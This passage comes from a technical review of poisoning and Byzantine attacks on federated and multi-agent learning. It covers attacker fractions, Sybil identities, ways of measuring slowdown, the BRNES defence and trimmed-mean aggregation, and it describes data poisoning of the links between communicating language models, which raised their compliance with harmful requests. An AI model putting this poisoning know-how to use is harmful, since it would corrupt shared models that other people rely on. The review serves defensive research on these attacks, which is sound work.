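where $\lambda$ is the learning rate (a different $\lambda$ from the earlier one), $B$ measures how strongly the attacker's rewards affect the team, and $L$ limits how sharply that effect can change. The harm term shrinks as the team grows, but the last term, an allowance for the worst case from the attacker's point of view, does not. If $\lambda B = 1$, $L = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the guaranteed harm is 0.20 in a team of four, 0.05 in a team of ten and zero in a team of 20. It falls faster than the attacker's share, though the actual harm may be larger than the guaranteed minimum.

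Ma and colleagues then kept one agent in four poisoned and increased the team from four agents to 100. The attack worked throughout, and they conclude that the proportion needed does not depend on team size. This is stronger than the evidence, which comes from one task and one algorithm. It shows that 25% was enough in the larger teams, but a smaller share might have been enough too. (In the cooperative bandits, by contrast, one attacker could mislead a team of any size at about the same total cost.)

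A server can also change an attacker's weight without changing the number of attackers. In one defence that Ma and colleagues tested, the server runs each policy for ten episodes and weights it by the reward it earns. In a two-agent team, if the honest agent's policy scored 300 and the attacker's scored 100, the attacker would have only 25% of the weight despite being half the team. This defence reduced the harm in simpler tasks but failed in the running task.

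### Shares of the data

In the language-model training that Blagoev and colleagues attacked, one malicious computer in four supplied a quarter of the answers, and two in eight would have had the same effect. If all the computers answer the same problems, the attacker supplies three of the 12 answers to each problem, but if each computer chooses its own problems, the attacker supplies all 12 answers to a quarter of all the problems.

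An attacker who supplies all the answers to a problem can also control how they score. Because scores are relative, 12 correct answers to the same problem would all score 0, and the models would learn nothing from them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest submitting gibberish for half of the answers, which raises the score of each correct, poisoned answer to +1. An attacker who chooses the problems can also pick ones that involve 2 + 2, which the arithmetic attack needs.

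The share of participants who are malicious differs from the share of data that is poisoned when attackers poison only some of their own data. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) tested this kind of attack on spam and malware detectors, which learn from labelled examples rather than by trial and error. With 40% of participants malicious and a quarter of each one's data poisoned, accuracy fell by only 0.81% for spam and 1.21% for malware. If all participants held equal amounts of data, 10% of the total was poisoned.

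The same share of data did far more damage in another system. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies language models that pass each other their internal activity instead of text. A small trained network, called a link, translates one model's activity into input for the next. The attacker adds harmful requests, paired with harmful answers, to the links' training data but does not change the models. The table shows how far the system complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four benchmarks.

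| Poisoned share of training data | Three models in a chain | Two experts and a summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| 10% | 56.1 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| 30% | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 76.2 |

In the system with two experts, raising the poisoned share of the examples from zero to 10% added 49 points, and raising it from 10% to 50% added only six more. At 10%, the attacker had added 212 examples to 1,904 harmless ones. The result may differ from the spam detector's partly because Huzaifa and colleagues measured the one behaviour that the poisoned examples taught, whereas a spam detector's accuracy depends on all its decisions.

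The share of links an attacker controls is also a poor measure of the damage. When Huzaifa and colleagues let an attacker retrain links directly, retraining only the last of the chain's two links produced a score of 70.0, and retraining both produced 67.0.

Poisoning less of the data can do more harm. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) kept the number of attackers at ten out of 30 agents in a simulated spacecraft-landing task and varied how much of each attacker's experience went into its false update. When the attackers used every step, the team's score fell by 37 points, less than the 50-point limit the paper sets for calling a defence successful. When they used a random 5.7% of steps, the score fell by 92 points. When they used about 5.7% of steps but chose those where the policy's choice of action was most uncertain, it fell by 148.

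An undecided policy is easier to push towards a bad action. The attackers also scaled every false update to a normal size, so an update based on every step probably spread the same push too thinly. The benefit of choosing steps carefully is less certain than the benefit of using few steps. Across three versions of the task, the team lost an average of 219 points when the attackers chose steps carefully and 116 when they chose at random, but random choice did more harm in one version.

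### Does harm grow in proportion?

Harm can grow more slowly or more quickly than the attacker fraction. In Huzaifa and colleagues' results, it levels off as the fraction rises. In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), a study of federated learning with 3,400 honest participants and a server that limited the size of each update, harm grew faster than the fraction. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points with 5% attackers, 3.7 with 10%, 7.5 with 20% and 17.0 with 30%.

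Some systems probably have a threshold. A median changes abruptly once attackers supply most of the sample, and drifting Q-values do little harm until a worse action has a higher Q-value than a better one. Other systems may have no threshold, or one that depends on the attacker's budget.

Testing only two or three fractions, as Hossain and La did, isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose a team loses 0 points with no attackers, 5 with 20% and 30 with 40%. A smooth curve and a sudden jump anywhere between 20% and 40% would both fit these numbers. Huzaifa and colleagues tested six rates, but none between 0% and 10%, where the steepest rise begins.

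An experiment to find a threshold would test many fractions, closely spaced around the suspected point, with enough runs at each to distinguish a jump from random variation. It would also need a large team, because the fraction can only change in steps of ten percentage points in a team of ten, compared with steps of one in a team of 100. The attackers' budget and the way they choose positions should stay the same throughout.

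It would also need to separate the harm attackers do from the effect of having fewer honest robots. In a team of ten with four attackers, only six robots contribute honest experience, so the team might learn more slowly even if the attackers stayed silent. A fair comparison is therefore with a team of six honest robots and no attackers. Ma and colleagues' tests have a related problem because they lowered the attacker fraction by adding honest agents, which also added experience.

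### Are 20% and 40% realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier studies of attacks meant to degrade a shared model assumed unrealistic fractions of malicious participants for very large networks, from 20% to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard, which used federated learning, had about a billion installations, so 25% would have meant 250 million compromised phones. The paper proposes limits of 0.1% for attackers who can only poison a device's data and 0.01% for those who can take over the device and alter its updates directly.

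Participants who alter their updates can do more harm than a larger group that poisons its data. On one image-recognition dataset, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% altered their updates. In both cases, the server took a plain average of the updates.

A robot fleet is different because each robot in a team of ten is 10% of the team, so an attacker needs only two robots to reach 20% and four to reach 40%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on small groups of professionally managed participants, such as banks, unlikely, and a well-run fleet might resemble such a group. But if all the robots run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in one may be able to take over every robot. The realistic cases may then be one stolen or tampered robot or a fully compromised fleet, and 20% to 40% would be a less natural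 choice of attacker fraction.

In an open network, an attacker can register new agents, so it may not need to take over existing ones. Creating many false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of trust in systems such as robot teams, warns that Sybil attacks can be devastating for many kinds of distributed system. Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits assume that the operator has prevented them.

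Suppose one robot in a team of ten is malicious and invents six more identities. It is 10% of the robots but has seven of the 16 identities, or 44%. If an honest robot asks three of the other 15 identities at random, the attacker controls at least two of them 45% of the time. Without the false identities, it could control at most one.

*Fake or Compromised?* estimates that a fake participant costs $1 and a compromised one $100. With 3,400 honest participants, an attacker would have to add 179 fakes to make up 5% of the total, which would cost $179. Compromising 5% of the existing participants would mean taking over 170 of them, at a cost of $17,000. At 5%, compromised participants reduced accuracy by 3.0 points and fakes by 1.4. But an attacker could reach 30% with fakes for $1,458 and do far more harm than either attack does at 5%.

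Robots that share a physical space can check whether several identities come from one machine. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) describes earlier methods that compare the directions from which radio messages arrive, and adds the opinions of trusted neighbours so that a team can reject false identities faster. Measuring direction can require several antennas, which are bulky for small moving robots. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) therefore looks for distinctive radio signatures that robots can detect with one antenna each, and considers attackers who vary their transmission power to avoid recognition. Agents that interact only over the internet lack these signals, so their operator has to check identities at registration or make them harder to obtain.

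## How slowdown is measured

The two grid-world studies, by Hossain and La and by Hossain and colleagues, together use four measures of the harm attackers do. These measures can give conflicting results for the same training run.

### Four measures

Steps to goal is the average number of moves taken to reach the target in an episode, so lower is better. The average depends on how researchers treat episodes in which no agent reaches the target. In their predator-prey test, Zhu and colleagues stop an episode after 2,500 steps. In their robot-soccer test, they average only over episodes that end in a goal, so a team that scored rarely but quickly would look good. They therefore also need their other measure, the percentage of episodes with a goal. When the average includes failed episodes, a few of them can raise it a lot. If 99% of episodes take 7.5 steps and 1% reach a limit of 1,000, the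 average is 17.4.

Episodes to best reward is the number of training episodes before the team's average reward reaches its highest level. In the grid world, this measure doesn't reflect how many moves a robot takes, because moves carry no penalty. A robot that crosses the freeway once and reaches the goal without a collision earns 10.5 points whether it makes 8 moves or 80. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their landmark test by measuring reward per step, with a penalty for every step on which no landmark is covered.

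The third measure is the change in Q-values, $\Delta Q$. It approaches zero as the Q-tables stop changing, so researchers can count the episodes until it falls below a threshold.

The fourth measure is wall-clock time, in seconds. It equals the number of episodes multiplied by the steps per episode and the seconds per step, so it also depends on the computer and on how much calculation each step needs. Hossain and colleagues call this measure "time to goal" and cite Zhu and colleagues for it, but Zhu and colleagues use "time to goal" to mean a number of steps.

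### Learning late and learning badly

A poisoned team may learn the same policy more slowly or learn a worse one. The slowdown factor measures the delay as the training needed to meet a fixed criterion under attack, divided by the training needed without attack. Lasting loss is the performance gap that remains after learning has settled.

Imagine a graph with training episodes along the bottom and steps to goal up the side. The curve for a team without attackers starts at 108 steps, drops steeply and flattens out at 8, with the excess over 8 halving every 250 episodes. Now add two poisoned teams. The late learner's curve has the same start and the same floor, but its excess takes 500 episodes to halve. Its slowdown factor is 2 whatever the criterion, and its lasting loss is zero. The bad learner's curve drops as fast as the clean one but flattens out at 12. Its lasting loss is 4 steps, and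 its slowdown factor depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Clean team | Bad learner | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 765 episodes | 896 episodes | 1.17 |
| 13 steps | 1,080 episodes | 1,646 episodes | 1.52 |
| 11 steps | 1,265 episodes | never | none |

A single measurement is not enough to tell the two poisoned teams apart. At episode 2,500, the late learner needs 11.1 steps and the bad learner needs 12.1. By episode 5,000, the late learner has almost caught up with the clean team, while the bad learner still needs 12 steps.

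### Three grids and three attacker fractions

Hossain and La trained teams on three grids: 5×5 with five robots and one obstacle, 10×10 with ten robots and three obstacles, and 15×15 with 20 robots and five obstacles. On each grid they made 0%, 20% or 40% of the robots attackers, who hid their false Q-values in the noise that advisors add for privacy. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the results are averages over ten runs. Steps to goal rose with the attacker fraction and with the size of the grid, but Hossain and La give exact figures only for the 10×10 grid:

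| Measure | No attackers | 20% attackers | 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to goal | 7.52 | 11.33 (+51%) | 12.36 (+64%) |
| Episodes to best reward | 2,500 | 3,500 (×1.4) | 4,000 (×1.6) |
| Episodes to the Q-value criterion | 2,360 | 2,800 (×1.19) | 3,280 (×1.39) |

The first two attackers added 3.8 steps, and the next two added 1.0. The share of the slowdown caused by the first two depends on the measure. They account for 79% of the extra steps, 67% of the delay in reaching the best reward and 48% of the delay in meeting the Q-value criterion. The delay in meeting that criterion grew roughly in proportion to the attacker fraction.

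The reward figures look coarse, since all three are multiples of 500. If Hossain and La read them off a curve to the nearest 500 episodes, the factor of 1.4 could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7.

Hossain and La's abstract describes the figures of 1.4 and 1.6 as increases in computational time, but they are ratios of episode counts. A poisoned team's episodes are also longer. If they were 51% longer throughout training, a team that needed 1.4 times as many episodes would make 2.1 times as many moves.

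### Optimal Q-values and slow robots

These results contain a puzzle. Hossain and La describe $\Delta Q$ as the average deviation of the Q-values from their optimal values, and their criterion is that it falls below 0.00001. Taken literally, the team with 20% attackers had almost perfect Q-tables by episode 2,800. Robots with almost perfect tables should take almost the shortest route, yet the figure for steps after 5,000 episodes is half as high again as the clean team's. Random exploration can't explain the gap, because every team moves at random 8% of the time. (There is no such puzzle about the rewards. The attacked team could earn the best reward from episode 3,500 on and still be slow.)

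The figure of 11.33 may be an average over all 5,000 episodes rather than the level at the end. The gap of 3.81 steps would then amount to about 19,000 extra steps over all of training. About 190 early episodes, each 100 steps longer than the clean team's, could produce this gap even if both teams finished equally good. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), which studies agents that jointly learn to predict rewards, similarly averages its errors over all previous steps.

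The clean team's figure of 7.52 steps also suggests that the reported values are averages over training. An episode ends when the first robot reaches the goal. If ten robots start in random cells and the goal is in a corner, the nearest robot is only about 3.2 moves away on average, and it is closer still if the goal is elsewhere. A well-trained team should therefore need far fewer than 7.52 steps, unless the robots start a long way from the goal. Hossain and La do not state how they choose the starting cells. However, they present the figures as values "after 5000 episodes", which would normally mean the final level.

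A second possibility is that the attackers themselves distort the average. Every episode ends when the first robot reaches the goal, so all the robots have taken the same number of steps, and counting the attackers makes no direct difference. But if the attackers don't head for the goal, only eight robots do when there are two attackers, and six when there are four. The average distance from the goal to the nearest of these robots rises from 3.2 moves with no attackers to 3.6 with two (12% more) and 4.1 with four (29% more). The attackers would therefore raise the number of steps even if they never sent a message. This effect is too small to explain increases of 51% and 64%. The second pair of attackers also adds more to the distance than the first, but less to the number of steps.

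Including the attackers in the average could also make $\Delta Q$ misleading. Xie and colleagues analyse an adversary that never changes its Q-values. If two of the ten robots behaved this way, including them would lower the average change by a fifth, and the team would seem closer to convergence than it was.

A third explanation, that the attackers were still giving false advice at episode 5,000, can't be reconciled with Q-values within 0.00001 of the optimum. Steady false advice could keep the honest robots slow because, in the simplified calculation of how false values spread, it holds their values away from the truth. But with Hossain and La's settings, the privacy noise in even one round of honest advice from five advisors typically shifts a stored value by about 0.07, 7,000 times the threshold. The noise would stop once the advisors had used up their answer budgets, but so would the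 false advice, unless the attackers ignored theirs.

The most convincing explanation is that the criterion detects stability rather than correctness. Hossain and colleagues use the same symbol for the change from one Q-value to the next, and consider the team stable when the average change goes to zero. If Hossain and La calculated the same thing, wrong values could pass the test, because an entry that should be 8 but has settled at 6.8 is no longer changing. In Figura and colleagues' network, all the agents' estimates converge, but every agent ends up serving the attacker.

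As written, Hossain and colleagues' formula subtracts the Q-value of one state and action from the Q-value of the next state and action on the robot's path. That difference would not reach zero even in a perfect Q-table, where a move that takes the robot next to the goal is worth 8 and the final move is worth 10. They presumably mean the difference between successive values of the same entry.

Meeting the convergence criterion may not mean that individual entries are stable, because both grid-world studies keep the learning rate at 0.1 instead of shrinking it. At that rate, the penalty for hitting a moving obstacle shifts an entry by 0.15, so individual entries probably never settle to within 0.00001. The average change can still fall that low if increases and decreases cancel out. In that case, meeting the criterion shows only that the values have stopped drifting in one direction.

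If $\Delta Q$ measures stability, there is no contradiction, and continued false advice could plausibly explain the extra steps. The 51% may reflect a lasting loss of performance or only a slow start, and the average over the last 100 episodes would show which. In either case, the 51% is not a slowdown factor, because it compares steps per episode rather than the amount of training.

### The BRNES experiment

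Hossain and colleagues designed BRNES as a defence, so their experiment compares methods of taking advice under the same attack. BRNES limits attackers by having each robot ask for advice only from robots in its neighbour zone, a square centred on itself, and keep a weight of 0.85 on its own Q-values.

On a grid of height $H$ and width $W$ with $N$ robots, the zone extends

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{H \times W}{N}}$$

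cells in each direction. For ten robots on a 10×10 grid, that is about 3.2 cells. The zone shrinks as robots become more crowded, so away from the walls it contains about four other robots whatever the size of the team. It also moves with the robot, and the robots start each episode in random positions, so an attacker is unlikely to stay close to one victim unless it deliberately follows it.

The attackers shuffled their Q-values and added noise. Hossain and colleagues compared BRNES with AdhocTD and DA-RL. In AdhocTD, an earlier method, agents decide when to ask for advice and when to answer partly by counting visits. DA-RL, Ye and colleagues' differential advising method, lets an advisor that has never been in the advisee's state answer from a slightly different one, with added noise to cover the difference. Neither method has a neighbour zone or a fixed weight on the robot's own values.

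The table gives the training times in seconds. The middle attacker fraction was 20% on the small grid (5×5, five robots) and 30% on the medium (10×10, ten robots) and large (30×30, 20 robots) grids.

| Grid | Method | No attackers | 20% or 30% | 40% | 40% ÷ none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | AdhocTD | 91 | 3,125 | 4,170 | 45.7 |
| Small | DA-RL | 700 | 777 | 970 | 1.4 |
| Small | BRNES | 552 | 585 | 754 | 1.4 |
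| Medium | AdhocTD | 750 | 14,846 | 15,640 | 20.8 |
| Medium | DA-RL | 1,033 | 2,470 | 2,660 | 2.6 |
| Medium | BRNES | 1,189 | 1,598 | 1,878 | 1.6 |
| Large | AdhocTD | 45,488 | 164,853 | 245,426 | 5.4 |
| Large | DA-RL | 71,479 | 95,173 | 146,296 | 2.0 |
| Large | BRNES | 61,694 | 73,741 | 103,787 | 1.7 |

On the medium grid, having 40% of agents as attackers made training take about 21 times as long with AdhocTD, 2.6 times as long with DA-RL and 1.6 times as long with BRNES.

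AdhocTD's ratio falls from 46 on the small grid to 5 on the large one, even though the attack added far more time there (about 200,000 seconds, compared with 4,100 on the small grid). The ratio falls because the clean team already needed more than 12 hours on the large grid. The time limit may also contribute, because the environment resets when an episode runs too long, so an attacked team can do no worse than run out of time in every episode.

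With BRNES, additional attackers did more harm than the first ones. On the small grid, the first 20% of attackers added 32 seconds and the next 20% added 169. On the large grid, the first 30% added about 12,000 seconds and the next 10% added 30,000. Hossain and La's step counts show the opposite pattern, so the finding that the first attackers do most of the harm may hold only for that attack, measure or grid.

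These ratios may not be slowdown factors in the strict sense. Hossain and colleagues define the measure as the "total average learning time" before reaching the goal. Twenty minutes is far too long for one short episode on a 10×10 grid, so the figures are probably totals over training. If every team trained for the same number of episodes, the ratio measures how much longer those episodes took, not how much more training the team needed to reach a given standard.

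Hossain and colleagues also count episodes until the Q-values stabilize. With 30% attackers on the medium grid, AdhocTD took about 900 episodes, DA-RL about 400 and BRNES fewer than 200. They don't give the matching counts without attackers, so slowdown factors can't be calculated from these figures.

### What "8.32x faster" compares

The BRNES paper's abstract describes the method as 8.32 times faster than non-private frameworks and 1.41 times faster than private ones. The 8.32 figure is AdhocTD's 15,640 seconds divided by BRNES's 1,878 seconds, both with 40% attackers on the medium grid. It compares two defences under the same attack, whereas a slowdown factor would compare one method with and without the attack.

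The two kinds of ratio are related as follows:

$$8.3 \approx \frac{20.8}{1.58} \times \frac{750}{1{,}189}$$

The first fraction, about 13, compares the two methods' increases under attack. The second is about 0.63, because without attackers BRNES takes 1.6 times as long as AdhocTD. The headline figure therefore understates how well BRNES resists the attack. Without attackers, the gap is much wider on the small grid, where BRNES takes six times as long. Hossain and colleagues attribute the extra time to the privacy noise and to the work of choosing a zone and weighting the advice.

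It also isn't clear what form the false advice took in the comparison with AdhocTD. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, AdhocTD's advisors recommend an action, whereas BRNES's advisors send Q-values. Zhu and colleagues built a separate Q-value version for their own comparison, but Hossain and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

### First arrival and last arrival

Hossain and La end an episode when the first robot arrives, while Hossain and colleagues end it when the last one does, so one study measures the fastest robot and the other the slowest. Suppose ten robots need 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12 steps, and false advice adds 40 steps to the slowest robot's path. The first robot still arrives at step 3, but the last arrives at step 52 instead of step 12. If false advice misled only a few robots, Hossain and La's measure could stay the same, while Hossain and colleagues' measure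 would make it look as if the whole team had slowed down.

Waiting for every agent to reach the goal also lets attackers cause delay by staying away from it, without sending false values. The attackers in the BRNES experiment probably did not do this, because stalling would have delayed all three methods, and BRNES's time on the medium grid rose by only 58%.

The stopping rule also affects learning. If an episode ends at the first arrival, only one robot receives the goal reward, but if it continues until all ten robots arrive, they all do. This may explain part of the difference between the studies. Hossain and La's clean team needed 2,360 episodes to meet its Q-value criterion, while the BRNES team needed fewer than 200 with 30% attackers on a grid of the same size. The teams' total arrivals at the goal were close, with about 2,400 for Hossain and La's and at most 2,000 for BRNES. The studies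 may also have used different thresholds, so "episodes to convergence" is a poor basis for comparing papers.

### Variation between runs

Neither study reports how much its results vary. Hossain and La average ten runs but give no standard deviation or confidence interval, and Hossain and colleagues do not state how many runs each reported time is based on.

Suppose the number of steps to goal had a standard deviation of 2 across runs. The difference between two ten-run averages would then have a standard error of about 0.9. The 3.8 steps added by the first two attackers would be far more than chance would explain, but the 1.0 added by the next two could be due to chance. The results would be good evidence that the attack slows the team, but would show very little about how the slowdown grows with the attacker fraction.

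Zhu and colleagues set a better standard. They repeated their predator-prey test 100 times, the soccer test 50 times and the landmark test 1,000 times. They called a difference significant only if a statistical test on the areas under the learning curves gave at least 95% confidence.

The area under a learning curve uses all the data, but it combines delay and lasting loss in one number. In the example with two poisoned teams, the late learner takes about 36,000 more steps than the clean team over 5,000 episodes, and the bad learner takes about 18,600 more. After 20,000 episodes, the late learner's excess is still 36,000 but the bad learner's has grown to 78,600, so which attack looks worse depends on when training stops.

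### Later work and deep learning

No later study appears to have repeated either grid-world experiment. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of exploiting privacy noise to federated learning and doesn't retest the robots.

In an earlier study with neural networks, *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge* (2020), several agents learned together to play the video games Pong and Breakout while some of them unknowingly performed wrong actions. In Pong, the system still converged with 10% wrong actions, though slightly unsteadily, but not with 20%. In Breakout, 10% was enough to prevent convergence, a difficulty that the grid-world experiments don't reveal. These percentages count actions, not agents, and the errors are closer to faults than to poisoning because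 nobody chose them.

If a team doesn't converge during training, its slowdown factor can't be calculated exactly. Training in this study lasted ten million steps, so if a clean team had converged after four million, a failed run would show only that the factor is above 2.5. Leaving failed runs out of the average would understate the attack's effect, and the error would grow as more runs failed.

Some studies, such as Ma and colleagues' work on federated reinforcement learning, report the drop in performance instead of a delay. But unless the learning curves have clearly flattened, a drop measured at a fixed cut-off could mean either that the team is learning more slowly or that it has learned the wrong behaviour.

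### Reporting a slowdown

Researchers should choose a convergence criterion before they run the experiment, and preferably more than one, since the slowdown factor can change with the criterion. For a ten-robot team, the criterion might be an average of nine steps or fewer over 100 test episodes. They should say when an episode ends, how they count one that runs out of time, and what the attackers do besides giving advice. The average should cover honest agents only, as it does in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Every defence needs its own baseline without attackers. Researchers should report the amount of training in total steps as well as episodes. Time in seconds is useful for comparing how much computation the defences need, but it can't replace either count.

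Test episodes should be separate from training. In their soccer test, Zhu and colleagues paused after every 20 training episodes and ran 100 test episodes with learning and sharing switched off. This measures what the agents have learned, without the effect of the advice they are receiving. In a poisoning study, a second set of test episodes with the attackers still advising would show how much of the harm would end with their removal. Measuring lasting loss requires training until the curves are flat, and the final level should be averaged over the last stretch rather than the whole run.

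A hypothetical result in this form might read: "With 20% attackers, honest robots needed 1.4 times as many training steps to meet the criterion (95% interval 1.2 to 1.7, 50 runs). Three runs never met it. In the final 100 test episodes, the robots took 0.6 more steps than the clean team with the attackers present and 0.2 more with them removed."

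## Aggregation rules that limit attackers

An aggregation rule is the formula an agent or server uses to combine the messages it receives. Every message contributes to a plain mean, so a single attacker can shift the result by any amount. The neighbour zones and fixed weights in BRNES reduce the influence of advice, but each robot still takes the plain mean of the advice it receives. Other rules limit how far a single message can move the result.

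### One false value among five

Suppose four honest agents report 1, 2, 3 and 10, and an attacker reports 100. The mean of the honest values is 4, but the mean of all five is 23.2. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, which leaves 2, 3 and 10 and gives 5. The median, or middle value, is 3.

By changing its report, the attacker can move the mean to any value, but it can move the trimmed mean only between 2 and 5 and the median only between 2 and 3. A report of 9.9 raises the trimmed mean to 4.97, almost as high as a report of 100 would, and seems to support the honest report of 10.

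These rules also ignore honest agents with unusual values. The median would still be 3 if the fourth honest agent had reported 1,000 instead of 10. If the attacker reports −100, the trimmed mean discards the honest 10 and falls to 2. Even when no agent lies, trimming reduces the four honest values to 2 and 3, so the result is 2.5 instead of 4.

The designer also has to guess how many attackers there are. If two attackers both report 100, discarding one value from each end leaves 2, 3, 10 and 100, and the trimmed mean is 28.75. Discarding two from each end would remove both false values, but also more of the honest ones.

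### Trimming in a network

Consensus learning has no central aggregator to do the trimming, so each agent trims the values it receives from its neighbours. Let $F$ be the largest number of attackers the designer wants to tolerate among any agent's neighbours. Each agent discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value.

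If at most $F$ neighbours send false values, a false value survives filtering only if it lies between two honest ones. A surviving 7 between an honest 3 and an honest 10 has the same effect as giving three sevenths of its weight to the 3 and four sevenths to the 10. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that any surviving false value can be replaced by honest values in this way. The attacker therefore cannot introduce a value from outside the honest range, but it can still change how much weight each honest agent gets.

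That is enough to shift the result. Suppose the four honest agents from the example all hear each other and the attacker, and $F = 1$. The attacker keeps reporting 100. The agents at 2, 3 and 10 each discard the 1 and the 100, and move to 5. The agent at 1 has no lower value to discard, so it discards only the 100 and moves to 4. Every agent has therefore used the 10, but only the agent at 1 has used the 1. After more rounds all four approach 5. If the attacker keeps reporting −100 instead, they all approach 2.

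Trimming can also prevent a team from agreeing even when every robot is honest. Suppose ten robots form two groups of five, and each robot has links to the other four in its group and to one partner in the other group. Every robot in one group starts with the value 0, and every robot in the other starts with 10. With $F = 1$, each robot discards its partner's value because it differs from the rest, so the two groups never agree.

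A condition called (2F+1)-robustness rules this out. It requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside that group. That agent discards at most $2F$ values, so it keeps at least one value from outside its group.

The most robust network is one in which everyone has a link to everyone else, and with $n$ agents its robustness is $n/2$, rounded up. Five agents can therefore tolerate one attacker, and ten can tolerate two. Four attackers require at least 17 agents, so a ten-robot team with 40% attackers falls outside the guarantee. (The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so trimming might still help such a team.)

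Checking the condition involves examining 28,501 pairs of groups in a 10-agent network and about 1.7 billion in a 20-agent network. Lee and Panagou point out that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is efficient for every network.

### Why the exact average is out of reach

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, prove that no rule can always recover the honest agents' average when agents have private, differing rewards, so any replacement for trimming will also sometimes fail to recover it.

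The proof considers ten agents, numbered 1 to 10, whose private rewards equal their numbers. It compares a situation where agent 1 is the attacker with one where agent 10 is. In both, the attacker follows the protocol, so agents 2 to 9 receive the same messages and must reach the same estimate. But the honest agents' average reward is 6 in the first situation and 5 in the second, so the estimate is wrong in at least one of them. This holds even if every agent can communicate with every other.

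A weaker goal is a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards, with any choice of weights. Hairi and colleagues show that even this goal can require giving some honest agents zero weight. Suppose up to two of ten agents are attackers, and the rewards are 1, 2, six 3s, 9 and 10. If the agents with 9 and 10 are the attackers, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 3. If the agents with 1 and 2 are the attackers, it lies between 3 and 10. The agents with 3 can't tell which case they are in, so they have to settle on 3, the only value in both ranges. In the first case, this gives zero weight to the honest agents with 1 and 2.

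In general, a rule can't guarantee influence to more honest agents than their total number minus $F$, which here is six out of eight. An agent that trims two values from each end of ten also keeps six. Trimming is therefore not especially wasteful, since any safe rule has to risk ignoring about as many honest agents.

The result depends on the agents having different rewards. In Hossain and La's grid world, all the robots have the same reward, so ignoring an honest robot loses some of its experience but doesn't change the team's goal.

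Hairi and colleagues also combine the trimmed mean with a standard method for learning to predict rewards. They prove that the honest agents eventually agree, but the value they agree on may keep changing. The proof assumes that each agent's estimate has a single parameter and that the team has at least $3F+1$ agents.

The test used ten agents, two of them malicious, which moved at random in a landmark-covering task while learning to predict the team's reward. The agents' estimates had 40 parameters, so the proof does not apply. Trimming did best overall across three attacks. Even under an attack designed to shift the combined value, its error was comparable to that of plain averaging with no attackers. With a rule called Krum, in which each agent adopts the single vector closest to a subset of the others, the honest agents agreed with one another but on bad estimates, so agreement is poor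 evidence that a defence has worked. The test measured only predictions, so it did not show whether the agents would have learned to act well.

### Trimming one number instead of many

Trimming each parameter separately can fail even when every parameter looks reasonable. In a 2021 paper on resilient consensus, Figura and colleagues give an example with two states, 0 and 1. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and each receives 4 less in state 1. They estimate the team's average reward with two parameters, its value in state 0 and the change from state 0 to state 1. The correct pair is (2, −4), but an attacker keeps sending (5, −10). With separate trimming, the agents' estimate for state 0 ends up above 3, the highest reward any honest agent receives there.

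Their remedy makes use of the fact that an honest update has only one degree of freedom. After each step, an honest agent changes its parameters in a direction that everyone knows, because all agents describe the state with the same features. Only the size of the change is private, and it depends on the agent's prediction error. An agent $i$ can therefore work out the error that a neighbour $j$ must have seen:

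$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{\phi^\top(\tilde{v}_j - v_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features, $v_i$ is agent $i$'s parameters, $\tilde{v}_j$ is what the neighbour sent, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In state 1 the features are (1, 1). Suppose agent $i$ holds (2, −4), the learning rate is 0.05, and a neighbour sends (2.05, −3.95). The formula gives $0.1/0.1 = 1$. For the attacker's (5, −10) it gives $-3/0.1 = -30$. The agent trims these single numbers, averages the rest, and makes the corresponding update itself. However many parameters the attacker sends, it can influence the update through only one number. (The calculation is exact only if both agents started the step with the same parameters.)

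Figura and colleagues prove that, in a (2F+1)-robust network, the honest agents agree and their policies end up near a local optimum for the honest team. The guarantee is only approximate because trimming gives some agents' rewards more weight than others. The possible error in the estimates grows with the differences between the agents' rewards and is zero if the rewards are identical. The proof also requires the attackers' behaviour to settle, because the task changes whenever an attacker changes how it acts.

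The paper defines $F$, which it calls $H$, inconsistently. Its abstract allows up to $H$ attackers near each honest agent, but its formal assumption allows only $H$ in the whole network. In a large team, the first limit permits many more attackers.

They tested the method on five agents in a six-by-six grid, a task like the one in their earlier attack paper, for 10,000 episodes and with five random seeds. One attacker ignored what the others sent, another sent constant values, and a third trained its shared estimates on the negative of the team's rewards. Without trimming, the honest agents did badly against all three. When the honest agents trimmed one value from each end, they learned near-optimal policies. Trimming barely hurt performance when there was no attacker. The agents used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five agents can meet the robustness condition with at most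 one attacker.

### Medoids

Another approach keeps each agent's parameters together instead of taking the median of each parameter separately. If three agents send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the separate medians give (0, 0, 0), which no agent sent and which isn't a weighted average of what they sent. Because a neural network's parameters work only in combination, such a result might be useless.

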